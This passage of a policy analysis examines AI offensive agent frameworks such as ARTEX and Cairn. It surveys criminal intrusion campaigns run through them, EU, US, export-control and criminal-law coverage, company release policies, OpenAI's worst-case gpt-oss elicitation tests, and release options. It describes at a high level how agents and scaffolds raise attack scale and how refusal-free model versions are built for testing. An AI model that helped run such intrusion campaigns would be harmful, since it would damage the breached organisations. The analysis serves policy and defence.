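None of these accounts compares the same models with and without the framework on the same targets. The closest thing to that comparison is a set of intrusions in which attackers used ordinary coding agents. In August the Israeli company Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had broken into seven organisations using Cursor, a coding tool. The man in Addis Ababa also used no offensive framework.

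The clearest difference is in human effort. The man in Addis Ababa needed more than 70 sessions per company, while the Cairn user's instructions for a campaign against 1,200 sites would fit in a text message. We would expect this if frameworks mainly save labour. But the man in Addis Ababa was using models from the start of the year, against different targets, and may have been less skilled. The Cairn user also had Claude Code, so the framework supplemented a capable agent rather than replacing a chat window.

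Labour could matter more than the success rate, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If the same models without Cairn had broken into 4 per cent of the sites instead of 8, at the same cost per attempt, each breach would have cost $100 instead of $50, which would hardly have discouraged anyone. If the success rate had stayed the same but each attempt had needed half an hour of a person's attention, the 1,200 attempts would have taken 600 hours. The hacker would have needed 15 weeks of full-time work, or four full-time helpers to finish in the same three weeks.

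## What do present laws and release policies say about components?

ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October 2026, citing criminal abuse rather than a legal order. Recent AI rules would have given the author little reason to act, because they apply to trained models and the companies that develop them. Older rules cover hacking software, but export controls exempt published code, and criminal liability usually depends on what the person sharing a program intends or knows.

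### Models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest model duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the legal category for the most advanced ones. They must test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed for this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026.

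Software added after training doesn't change that count. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and a scaffold improves its results on some task as much as five times the training compute would. On that task, the model with the scaffold would perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, but the legal count would still be 5 × 10^24, half the threshold.

The European Commission can also place a model in the strictest category even if it falls below the threshold. It acknowledges that such models may pose systemic risks, and mentions scaffolding as one way this could happen. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for these decisions, which include a model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A component could therefore help push a model into the category, but the new duties would fall on the model's provider, not the component's developer.

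Building a framework around someone else's model also does not make the builder a model provider, because it uses no training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Realistic scaffolds in the Code of Practice

Providers can meet the duties for the most advanced models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full as *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models "and not AI systems", but it treats the software around a model as part of the model's risk. Its list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, and its definition of a model covers versions with different tools.

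The Code requires a company's testers to match likely misusers' ability to bring out what a model can do, and to match the scaffolds and tools that people are expected to use with it. These include integrations already in use with similar models, if the company knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. After the FBI's November alert, no large developer could easily claim not to know about ARTEX. The wording therefore seems to require that a new model's cyber tests include a framework comparable to ARTEX, although the Code doesn't name any.

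A company must also leave a safety margin for improvements made after the tests and for weak elicitation during them, though the Code doesn't specify its size. The Code requires an updated risk report if new tools for the model, or changes in its use in other systems, undermine the case for its safety. The company must finish the new assessment before releasing such a change itself, but has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of a change made by outsiders. The Code suggests watching software repositories and known malware for signs of such uses.

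These rules work better for hosted models than for open weights, which a company cannot withdraw when a dangerous new framework appears.

It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will interpret the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the model duties was due to begin only on 2 August 2026. The drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

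The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reported testing practices with the Code's standard. The reported methods included flexible token limits in cyber tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own tests that covers building scaffolds and using outside tools. It also runs elicitation experiments to model different kinds of attacker, and such experiments would be one way to meet the Code's requirement on misusers.

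### The exemption for free components

The AI Act mentions components directly in Article 25(4), which concerns high-risk systems. "High-risk" is a legal category based mainly on use, and it includes software for screening job applicants. A company that builds such software may buy a model and a connector to a personnel database. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the company and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act.

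Suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence have no such duty, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model. A free licence would therefore excuse the developer of the connector but not the developer of the model. The accompanying explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, says lawmakers should not impose these duties on developers of free components but should encourage them to document their work.

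Article 25(4) is meant to help makers of regulated products get information from their suppliers and has little to do with misuse, so its exemption for components but not models does not show that lawmakers thought only models were dangerous. Even without the exemption, the developer of an offensive framework would owe that information only to companies that built the framework into a high-risk system, and would have no duty under this article to consider what criminals might do with the code.

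The duties that Article 25(4) supports also do not yet apply to many systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick, another law firm, reports in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the amending law moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

A framework might itself count as an AI system once someone connects a model to it. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists an exemption, Article 2(12), for AI systems released under free licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption surprisingly limited because it does not apply to prohibited or high-risk systems. But an agent for breaking into computers would probably still qualify, because the Act's prohibitions concern practices such as social scoring and its high-risk list has no entry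 for hacking tools. Other laws already cover those tools.

The exemptions depend on the software being free in practice. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page defines free and open-source components broadly, to include software, data, models and tools. Under the recital, anyone who charges for a component loses the exemption, but merely posting it in an open repository doesn't count as charging. The paid copies of ARTEX would therefore be in a different legal position from the free ones, though it is hard to see which of the Act's duties would apply to them.

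### US laws and bills on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its scope by training compute. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes any later fine-tuning but, as with the EU figure, adding a scaffold does not increase it.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

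According to Transformer, the three proposals target advanced models and their developers, so a framework published without a model would seem to fall outside all of them. The evaluations could still involve testing models with frameworks, as the EU's Code requires.

The SAFE AI Act might affect components indirectly, since it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An agent takes such actions through its tools, so a developer might want more control over which tools people connect. But the liability would fall on the model's developer, not the framework's author, and a break-in would be hard to call "unintended" if the user had ordered it.

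### What the companies' own policies cover

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. The three treat scaffolds differently.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, does not mention scaffolds. It commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, with evidence about their capabilities, but does not specify what software the capability tests should use. Earlier versions were more specific. The October 2024 version required testers to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, and it required a full reassessment once six months of improvements made after training had accumulated.

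Anthropic's policy is also a poor fit for offensive frameworks because none of its four capability thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by AI systems, and one covers automated research. The company deals with other kinds of misuse under its usage policy.

Letting the company choose its test software can lead to weak tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations in its policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

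The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for testers to equip a model with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that test results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is the most detailed of the three. Under the framework, testers should use the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to approximate the most that the expected adversary could get out of the model. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The framework also covers any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, so a new agent can need a review even if its underlying model has already had one.

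None of these versions sets conditions for publishing a scaffold without a model. OpenAI's rule on agentic systems comes closest, but a scaffold has no capability to test until someone connects a model to it. Under these policies, each company can therefore publish agent software such as Codex CLI without a safety review, as long as the release doesn't change what its own models can do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

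OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger one. They adapted one version for biology and another for computer intrusion, then tested the first with a web browser and the second with a browser and a command line.

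The imagined adversary was an expert team with millions of dollars to spend on computing, far from a low-skill actor. But novices could benefit if such a team published its results, and people had already published versions of other open-weight models that did not refuse requests.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get elsewhere, enabling them to create known biological threats. Most of the tests, however, measured only the model's own performance on harmless tasks rather than how much it helped novices.

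In biology, the adapted model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and below it on the rest. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to release. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the adapted model performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

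On intrusion, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also let the model choose among several possible next steps, but this helped only slightly, and none of their extra methods added more than four points.

The browser's value depended heavily on the task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. In the intrusion puzzles, the model did not try to use the browser 74 per cent of the time, and browsing found something useful in only 4 per cent of cases. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and abandoning good approaches too early.

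The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study is a useful example of testing a model and components together before an irreversible release, but it is weaker evidence about the worst case than its title suggests. Wallace and colleagues say their scaffolds were simple and that other researchers have improved results by dividing work among several agents. They also did not adapt the competing models in the same way, but that probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the release added little risk.

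The paper acknowledges that if each new open-weight model is only slightly better than the last, every release can pass a comparison with existing models while the total risk becomes severe. The test also could not include components that did not yet exist. ARTEX appeared about a year later, and anyone who had downloaded gpt-oss could connect it to the model.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the adapted model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level puzzles, and thought that so many attempts would deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed. That assumption has since become less reassuring. The hacker who used Cairn made over 1,200 attempts but spread them over as many websites, so a failure at one company did not warn the next.

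### Export controls and published code

Governments began to control hacking software long before language models could use it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, added tools for computer intrusion to its control list in 2013. It defines "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring or defeats protections to take or change data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions. The control covers systems and programs specially designed to create, deliver or command such software, but not the intrusion software itself.

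A framework whose agents write and run attack code might fit that description. The words "specially designed" would probably exclude general agents such as OpenClaw, and Cairn's author could argue that they exclude Cairn too.

Export controls hardly matter for free frameworks, because Wassenaar's lists exclude software in the public domain, meaning software that people can pass on without restriction, apart from copyright. US export regulations likewise exclude published software, including code that anyone can download from a public website. The United States has applied Wassenaar's controls on intrusion software since March 2022. It had abandoned a stricter 2015 proposal after security researchers objected, fearing it would stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders.

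As a result, a company may need a licence to sell an intrusion platform to one foreign customer but not to release it free to everyone. Later versions of ARTEX, which its author said would be closed source, could lose the exclusion in a member country, though China is not a member.

The United States briefly treated models the same way. In January 2025 it announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights, and in May it said it would rescind the rule. The EU's exemption is narrower because it excuses free components, but not general-purpose models, from supplier duties.

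### Offences for making and sharing hacking tools

Criminal law can apply to a program even if it is free. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to make it an offence to produce, sell or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes. The person must also intend someone to use it for such a crime. The article expressly protects tools for authorised testing, which is the purpose ARTEX's author claimed.

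Countries can opt out of much of Article 6, including its application to programs, but they must still criminalise the sale and distribution of stolen passwords. The United States partly opted out, for programs designed primarily to damage data or disrupt systems.

Security professionals have worried about such laws because they use the same programs as criminals. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court considered complaints about the German version of the offence and found that it covers a program only if someone developed or altered it with criminal use in mind, even if the program is useful for crime. The complainants, who worked with dual-use programs, therefore had no reason to fear prosecution for ordinary security work.

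Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who makes or supplies a program intending it to help commit a computer crime, and anyone who supplies one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. Crown Prosecution Service guidance has told prosecutors to consider what thought a supplier gave to likely users, for example whether the supplier sent the program to a vetted list of professionals or posted it on an open website.

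That test could be a problem for people who share a framework after reports of criminal use. Someone who published one in July might honestly have expected only professionals to use it, but anyone in the UK who reposted it in late November would find that harder to argue. A prosecutor would still have to prove what that person believed, and "likely" is hard to apply to a program with thousands of unknown users.

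Because ARTEX's author is Chinese, China's law may matter more than any of these. Article 285 of its Criminal Law covers supplying programs made specifically for intruding into or illegally controlling computers. It also covers supplying any program to someone the supplier knows is committing such crimes. Both offences require serious circumstances. The outcome for a testing tool would depend largely on whether a court decided it was made specifically for intrusion.

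These offences allow courts to punish an author or distributor afterwards, and the threat may deter some people from publishing. The offences don't require anyone to test a framework, restrict who gets it or warn the authorities before release.

### GitHub's rules

A code-hosting site can remove a program without proving a crime. GitHub revised its policy in June 2021, after it had angered security researchers by removing code for attacking Microsoft Exchange. The revised policy explicitly allows dual-use security tools and research on malware and software flaws, and assumes that people publish them with good intentions.

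Users may not use GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for instance as a server that delivers malware to victims. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may also restrict dual-use code to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses its platform for delivery. It would usually require people to log in to see the code, and would remove it only as a last resort.

An attacker who downloads a framework from GitHub and runs it elsewhere doesn't clearly meet that condition, because the attack no longer depends on GitHub. The policy therefore gives GitHub a stronger basis for acting against a repository used to send malware to victims than against one that supplies tools to attackers.

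### Which rules apply to a free framework?

The table considers a framework like ARTEX, published without charge and without a model.

| Instrument | What it covers | Does a free agent framework fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The most advanced models of companies that sign it | Only as software to use in testing a model |
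| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Suppliers of parts for high-risk systems | No, free components are exempt |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(12) | Exempts AI systems under free licences, unless prohibited or high-risk | Probably exempt, if it counts as an AI system at all |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts (proposed) | Advanced models and their developers | Apparently not |
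| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies | The company's own models and, for OpenAI, some agents | No, though the latter two call for tests with scaffolds |
| Wassenaar and US export controls | Software specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software | No, while anyone can obtain and share it |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Only with criminal intent, and countries can opt out |
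| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program that someone makes or supplies for computer crime | Yes, if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it likely |
| China's Criminal Law, Article 285 | Programs made specifically for intrusion, or knowingly supplied to offenders | Possibly, depending on its purpose and the supplier's knowledge |
| GitHub's policy | Code hosted on GitHub | Yes, but the policy generally allows dual-use tools |

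## Should release policies cover components as well as weights?

The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks of those models, but whoever writes a free attack framework can post it without doing so. Frameworks need a model to do anything, which is some reason to treat them differently, though weights alone can't break into a network either. A policy on components could range from asking authors to test a framework with current models before posting it to forbidding them to post it. The milder measures are easier to defend, and they make more sense for frameworks built for attack than for general-purpose scaffolds.

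### Risk judgements that expire

A developer can test a model only with the components that exist at the time. Let s(m, c) be the score of model m on some harmful task when it runs with component c. What outsiders can get out of the model at time t is then

capability(m, t) = the highest s(m, c) among the components available at time t.

Copies of published code persist, so the choice of components keeps growing. A model's highest achievable score can therefore rise after its release, but it can't fall. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent with the best scaffold available at release, and its developer would not have released it at 40 per cent. If a new framework raises the score to 45 per cent a year later, the score no longer justifies the release, even though the weights haven't changed.

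The developer of a hosted model can still withdraw access, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to do so among five properties that set open models apart. Once the weights are public, new components are the only part of the agent that anyone can still withhold, which is the best reason for a release policy to cover them.

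However, a framework author's tests with today's open-weight models also go out of date when a better model comes out. The argument therefore supports repeated tests of models and frameworks together more than it supports a rule about components alone.

It is also unclear how much components added later usually improve performance. AISI's specialists gained nearly 10 points on security tasks by improving their agent, and when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on intrusion, its extra methods added at most four points. A safety margin of 15 points would have covered both gains, but not the gaps of 34 to 48 points between general and specialised scaffolds in software repair.

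### What a beginner cannot build

By definition, low-skill actors can't build the software themselves, so they gain from a finished package. Older security tools show that packaging matters. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* describes how researchers counted the servers that intruders use to control hijacked computers. A quarter of them ran either Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool (1,441 servers), or its free counterpart Metasploit (1,122). The researchers attributed the tools' popularity to graphical interfaces and thorough documentation, which help relatively inexperienced attackers. ARTEX similarly offers a console and accepts goals in ordinary language.

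Agencies have also reported misuse of only a few frameworks. CISA named five. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), warnings from the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies named four of the same five, plus a harness from the AI company DeepSeek. A policy that reached half a dozen authors might therefore affect a large share of known attacks. The Italian agency said that agents let attackers, "even those with little structure", work at a scale that used to depend on skilled staff. But "little structure" describes small or loosely organised groups, which may still be skilled.

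Part of this concentration may come from how investigators search. A company can scan the internet for ARTEX consoles because they are recognisable, but nobody can scan for a coding agent on an attacker's laptop. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, describes a Chinese-speaking operator who used a fleet of commercial and open-source coding agents to attack targets across the internet and, separately, to try to steal from cryptocurrency organisations. A policy limited to purpose-built frameworks would have missed this operator, and if those frameworks became scarce, other attackers could switch to the same method.

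### Code that anyone can copy or rewrite

Weights are expensive to make. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models, which took 3.3 million hours of processor time, at around $6 million. A working scaffold, by contrast, can be written in 100 lines of code. If a developer keeps a framework private, someone else can write a similar one, and coding agents have made this much easier.

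Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks at IBM, describes a related change in the company's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Six years ago, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique had to set up a lab, work through failures and practise, which gave defenders time to prepare. Fussell thinks patience and a fairly good model can now replace much of that learning.

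Supporters of a rule for components can reply that easy copying is a reason to act before publication, because acting afterwards is hopeless. They can also argue that rewriting a framework takes some judgement about what it should do, which a beginner may not have. The second argument is fair for now, but it weakens as coding agents need less direction.

Opponents can also argue that restricting models would achieve more, because models are scarcer than components. But once an open-weight model catches up, usually within months, the model and the components are both freely available, and restricting newer models doesn't prevent attacks that the open-weight model can already carry out.

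Opponents of covering components have their strongest case with general-purpose scaffolds. The loop that repairs a calendar program can also run an intrusion, and millions of people use such software for ordinary work. Any rule that restricted the loop would also restrict programming. Frameworks that come with attack tools and instructions for finding and entering targets are easier to single out, although some, such as Cairn, are borderline. HexStrike AI, another framework on CISA's list, connects general models to security tools through the same protocol that a calendar plugin uses, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. Its developer released it openly, and alleged criminals were soon discussing it in underground forums.

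### The dispute over Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Security professionals were arguing about whether to release attack tools long before AI agents existed. HD Moore, who created Metasploit, said criminals were hoarding attack methods that defenders couldn't see, and that releasing Metasploit for free would help "level the playing field". In an account published by Ivanti, a software company, Moore accepted that some users would be script kiddies, or unskilled attackers, but called this a minor downside compared with the benefit.

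In 2019 the security specialist Andrew Thompson reopened the dispute over attack tools. He objected to their unrestricted availability rather than to the tools themselves, according to SC Media's *What one threat group's work tells us*. Critics replied that restricting them would mean restricting everything an attacker might use, including ordinary administration software. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post on the dispute, calls this a false dilemma, because tools fall on a spectrum and a restriction could apply to only some classes. A release policy for agents could likewise cover some classes of components and not others.

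There is evidence both for and against extending release policies to components. Criminals used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, and had taken over more than 80 per cent of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. According to Microsoft, attackers tried to infect about 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years. Public tools also make attackers harder to identify because anyone could have used them, according to TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders*. But Fussell credits open publication with teaching newcomers and letting defenders build ways to detect each technique. Those benefits are plausible but much harder to count than break-ins.

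The best figures concern a narrower practice, the publication of exploit code (programs that each take advantage of one particular flaw). The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* analysed flaws from 2017 to 2020 with data from nearly 500 organisations. When someone published exploit code before a fix was available, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also fixed these flaws about 10 days more slowly, although supporters of early publication had expected it to speed up repairs. The Cyentia Institute also found that flaws with public code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation as flaws without it.

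The 15-fold difference probably overstates the effect of publication, because people tend to write exploit code for the flaws that attackers care about most. Cyentia Institute's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs* found that early code did not speed up the release of detection signatures, the patterns by which security software recognises an attack, so earlier detection by defenders looks like a weak explanation for the difference. But attackers often manage without public code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two thirds of observed exploitation had no known published code behind it, though many of these attacks don't need any.

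Cobalt Strike's owner sells the tool only to approved customers, yet criminals have used it for years. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) cites this as a reason to doubt that restrictions work. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Weaponization of Pen-Testing Tools* reports that criminal markets offered cracked versions with extra features for avoiding detection.

In 2023 the owner, Fortra, began a crackdown with Microsoft and a health-sector security group. Two years later, the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) also reports that the company cut attackers' dwell time in the United States to under a week, largely by sending automated takedown notices to hosting companies.

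This is encouraging evidence for sustained enforcement, but the figure comes from Fortra and counts only visible copies. Some criminals may have hidden their copies better or changed tools, so attacks may have fallen by much less than 80 per cent. Fortra could also object to unauthorised copies because it owned the program and required a licence for each copy, whereas the author of an open-source framework has already given everyone permission to copy it.

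### A marginal-risk test for a framework

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing open models, and the method can be adapted to frameworks. It estimates marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing technology. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The steps would apply to a framework like ARTEX as follows.

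1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor should specify an attacker, a goal and the attacker's resources. Here, a person of modest skill wants to steal data from as many companies as possible. State-backed groups need a separate analysis, because one of them had already built its own framework in 2025.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Without ARTEX, this person could use Metasploit, a rented criminal service or, like the man in Addis Ababa, an ordinary coding agent.
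3. **Describe the existing defences.** Since the frameworks use familiar techniques, software updates and a second login step still help. Speed is a weakness of these defences, because some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The Seoul case and the Cairn campaign against commercial websites both suggest a gain in scale, though neither isolates the framework, and the evidence that it enables complete beginners is thin.
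5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** According to Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed. CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity and for security tools that suddenly stop working. Testers can also run the same frameworks on their own networks. But Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents tend to be more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval.
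6. **State the uncertainties.** Nobody knows who runs most of the exposed consoles, and a better open-weight model could change the answers to several of these questions.

On this evidence, ARTEX probably added considerable risk by increasing the scale of attacks. It is unclear how much more it added by helping people who could not have attacked without it. A general-purpose scaffold would add much less risk, because anyone can already get a working agent loop.

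The answer depends on the baseline. A framework similar to ARTEX would add little if released today, because copies of ARTEX are already widespread. A long series of such frameworks could therefore pass one at a time, as with open-weight models. Comparing free release with release to approved testers avoids some of this problem, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow such baselines.

Their example shows how fast an assessment can go out of date. In 2024 they rated the marginal risk of open models for automatically finding software flaws as low, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this and because attackers already had tools such as Metasploit. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Two years later, a hacker apparently used a DeepSeek model with Cairn to find ways into commercial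 websites.

The test is not enough to decide whether to release something. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of keeping something private. A framework could add risk and still be worth publishing if it helped defenders fix enough weaknesses. For ARTEX, there is far more public evidence about break-ins than about repairs.

### Comparing the options

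Governments, companies and authors could respond to attack frameworks at several points. The table compares seven options.

| Option | Whom it would stop or slow | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or partial release | People who can't rebuild what is missing | Defenders have to wait too | Another author or a coding agent fills the gap |
| Verified access | People without professional credentials | Vetting, and the exclusion of students and independent researchers | Leaks, cracked copies and dishonest customers |
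| Safe defaults | Careless or inexperienced users | Extra steps for professionals | Someone publishes a version without them |
| Screening by code hosts and plugin registries | People who rely on well-known sites | Wrongful removal of security research | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Monitoring by model providers | Users of hosted models | Less privacy, and obstacles for genuine testers | Attackers use open weights or stolen accounts |
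| Limits on weights | People who can't get a capable model any other way | Less research, competition and private use | Earlier models remain, and other countries may not take part |
| Faster defence | Attackers of every kind | Money and staff time for every possible victim | Some organisations can't keep up |

Delay is most useful when defenders know what to do with the time. Someone who finds a single flaw can wait for the fix before publishing, and Cyentia's results support doing so. A framework works against many flaws in many products, so there is no single fix to wait for. A few months' notice could still let security companies learn to recognise the framework's activity. Fussell describes two kinds of partial release. Some conference speakers explain a technique but hold back the full code, and some authors give their tools only to people they know.

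OpenAI already offers verified access to models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) describes how the security company SpecterOps used models from the programme to build a toolkit that finds the traces AI agents leave on computers. SpecterOps then published the toolkit as open source. It is meant for authorised security teams and comes with advice for defenders, but its release shows that vetting a model's users doesn't control who gets the components they build. Limiting tools to verified users also makes it harder for newcomers to learn the profession, because they learn from public tools.

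Attackers used CyberStrikeAI even though it came with features for human oversight and record-keeping, and its page told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. A framework could have a stronger safe default, such as requiring proof that the user controls the target. Anyone who can program could remove that check from open-source code and share the modified version, so it would mainly stop beginners who had only the original.

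Code hosts can remove a harmful tool quickly and still be too late to stop people copying it. On 12 May 2026, a complete offensive framework appeared on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs reports that GitHub seems to have removed it shortly afterwards, but several people had already copied it. Screening before publication would avoid this problem, but the host would have to judge from the code alone whether a tool was meant for testing or for crime. Plugin registries face the same difficulty with connectors and skill files.

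Monitoring by model providers also covers attackers who use ordinary coding agents, whom rules about frameworks would miss. But attackers can be hard to distinguish from professional testers, who make similar requests. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the same request to search for software flaws may be legitimate or malicious. The FBI found that ARTEX users tend to choose cheap models with few safeguards, which suggests that many attackers already avoid the strictest providers.

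Limits on releasing weights would stop people from combining a free framework with a capable model they run privately, at least for future models. They would also have the broadest drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues say that open models benefit scientific research and competition, and let hospitals and others process sensitive data without sending it to a developer. Limiting weights to contain a few attack frameworks would be drastic, though governments may have stronger reasons to consider it, such as biological risks.

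Faster defence is the only option that also works against people who already have everything they need. Defenders could be much faster. In Cyentia's data, organisations took about 22 days to reach a given level of repair for flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and more than 900 days for Linux or SAP. CISA recommends that organisations approve and test containment measures in advance, so that staff can cut off an intruder without waiting for permission. Advance approval would reduce the disadvantage that Shahriar and colleagues found in defensive agents. But the work falls to the victims, and a small business or town hall may have no security staff to do it.

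Monitoring and faster defence are the sensible choices for general-purpose scaffolds, since restricting the software would burden a huge number of legitimate users for little gain. A period of verified access before any public release also seems reasonable for frameworks built for attack. It would slow beginners more than experts, and testers would still have the tool. But it would depend heavily on developers' cooperation, because anyone who disagreed could publish a similar framework.

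### What ARTEX's withdrawal can show

A different policy is to take code down after criminals have begun to use it, as happened with ARTEX. By then it was too late to stop the code from spreading. One distributor, asked about requests to remove a copy, told Cox, "I'm not going to remove the repository."

A second withdrawal has had much the same result so far. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and removed it from public sites about two months later because of abuse. The Hacker News reports that GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 copies, and that independent versions stayed online.

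Withdrawing a tool can also create new dangers. ARTEX's author has stopped updating the public version, Cox reports, so anyone who wants it has to trust a stranger's copy. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer of whoever ran it. A professional security tester who installed that copy could expose a client's network.

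Neither withdrawal shows what would have happened if the author had never published the code. Suppose that, of every 100 people who misused ARTEX, 60 would otherwise have used Cairn or another attack framework, 25 would have used an ordinary coding agent, and 15 would have attacked nobody. Keeping ARTEX private would have stopped the 15 and perhaps slowed the 25. If every developer of an attack framework had kept it private, the 60 would also have had to find another method or give up, so a common policy could achieve much more than one author acting alone.

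These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be very different. Intezer's count of 8,427 consoles covers only people who ran ARTEX after it became public. The count would be the same whether 2 or 80 of every 100 attackers would have done nothing without ARTEX.
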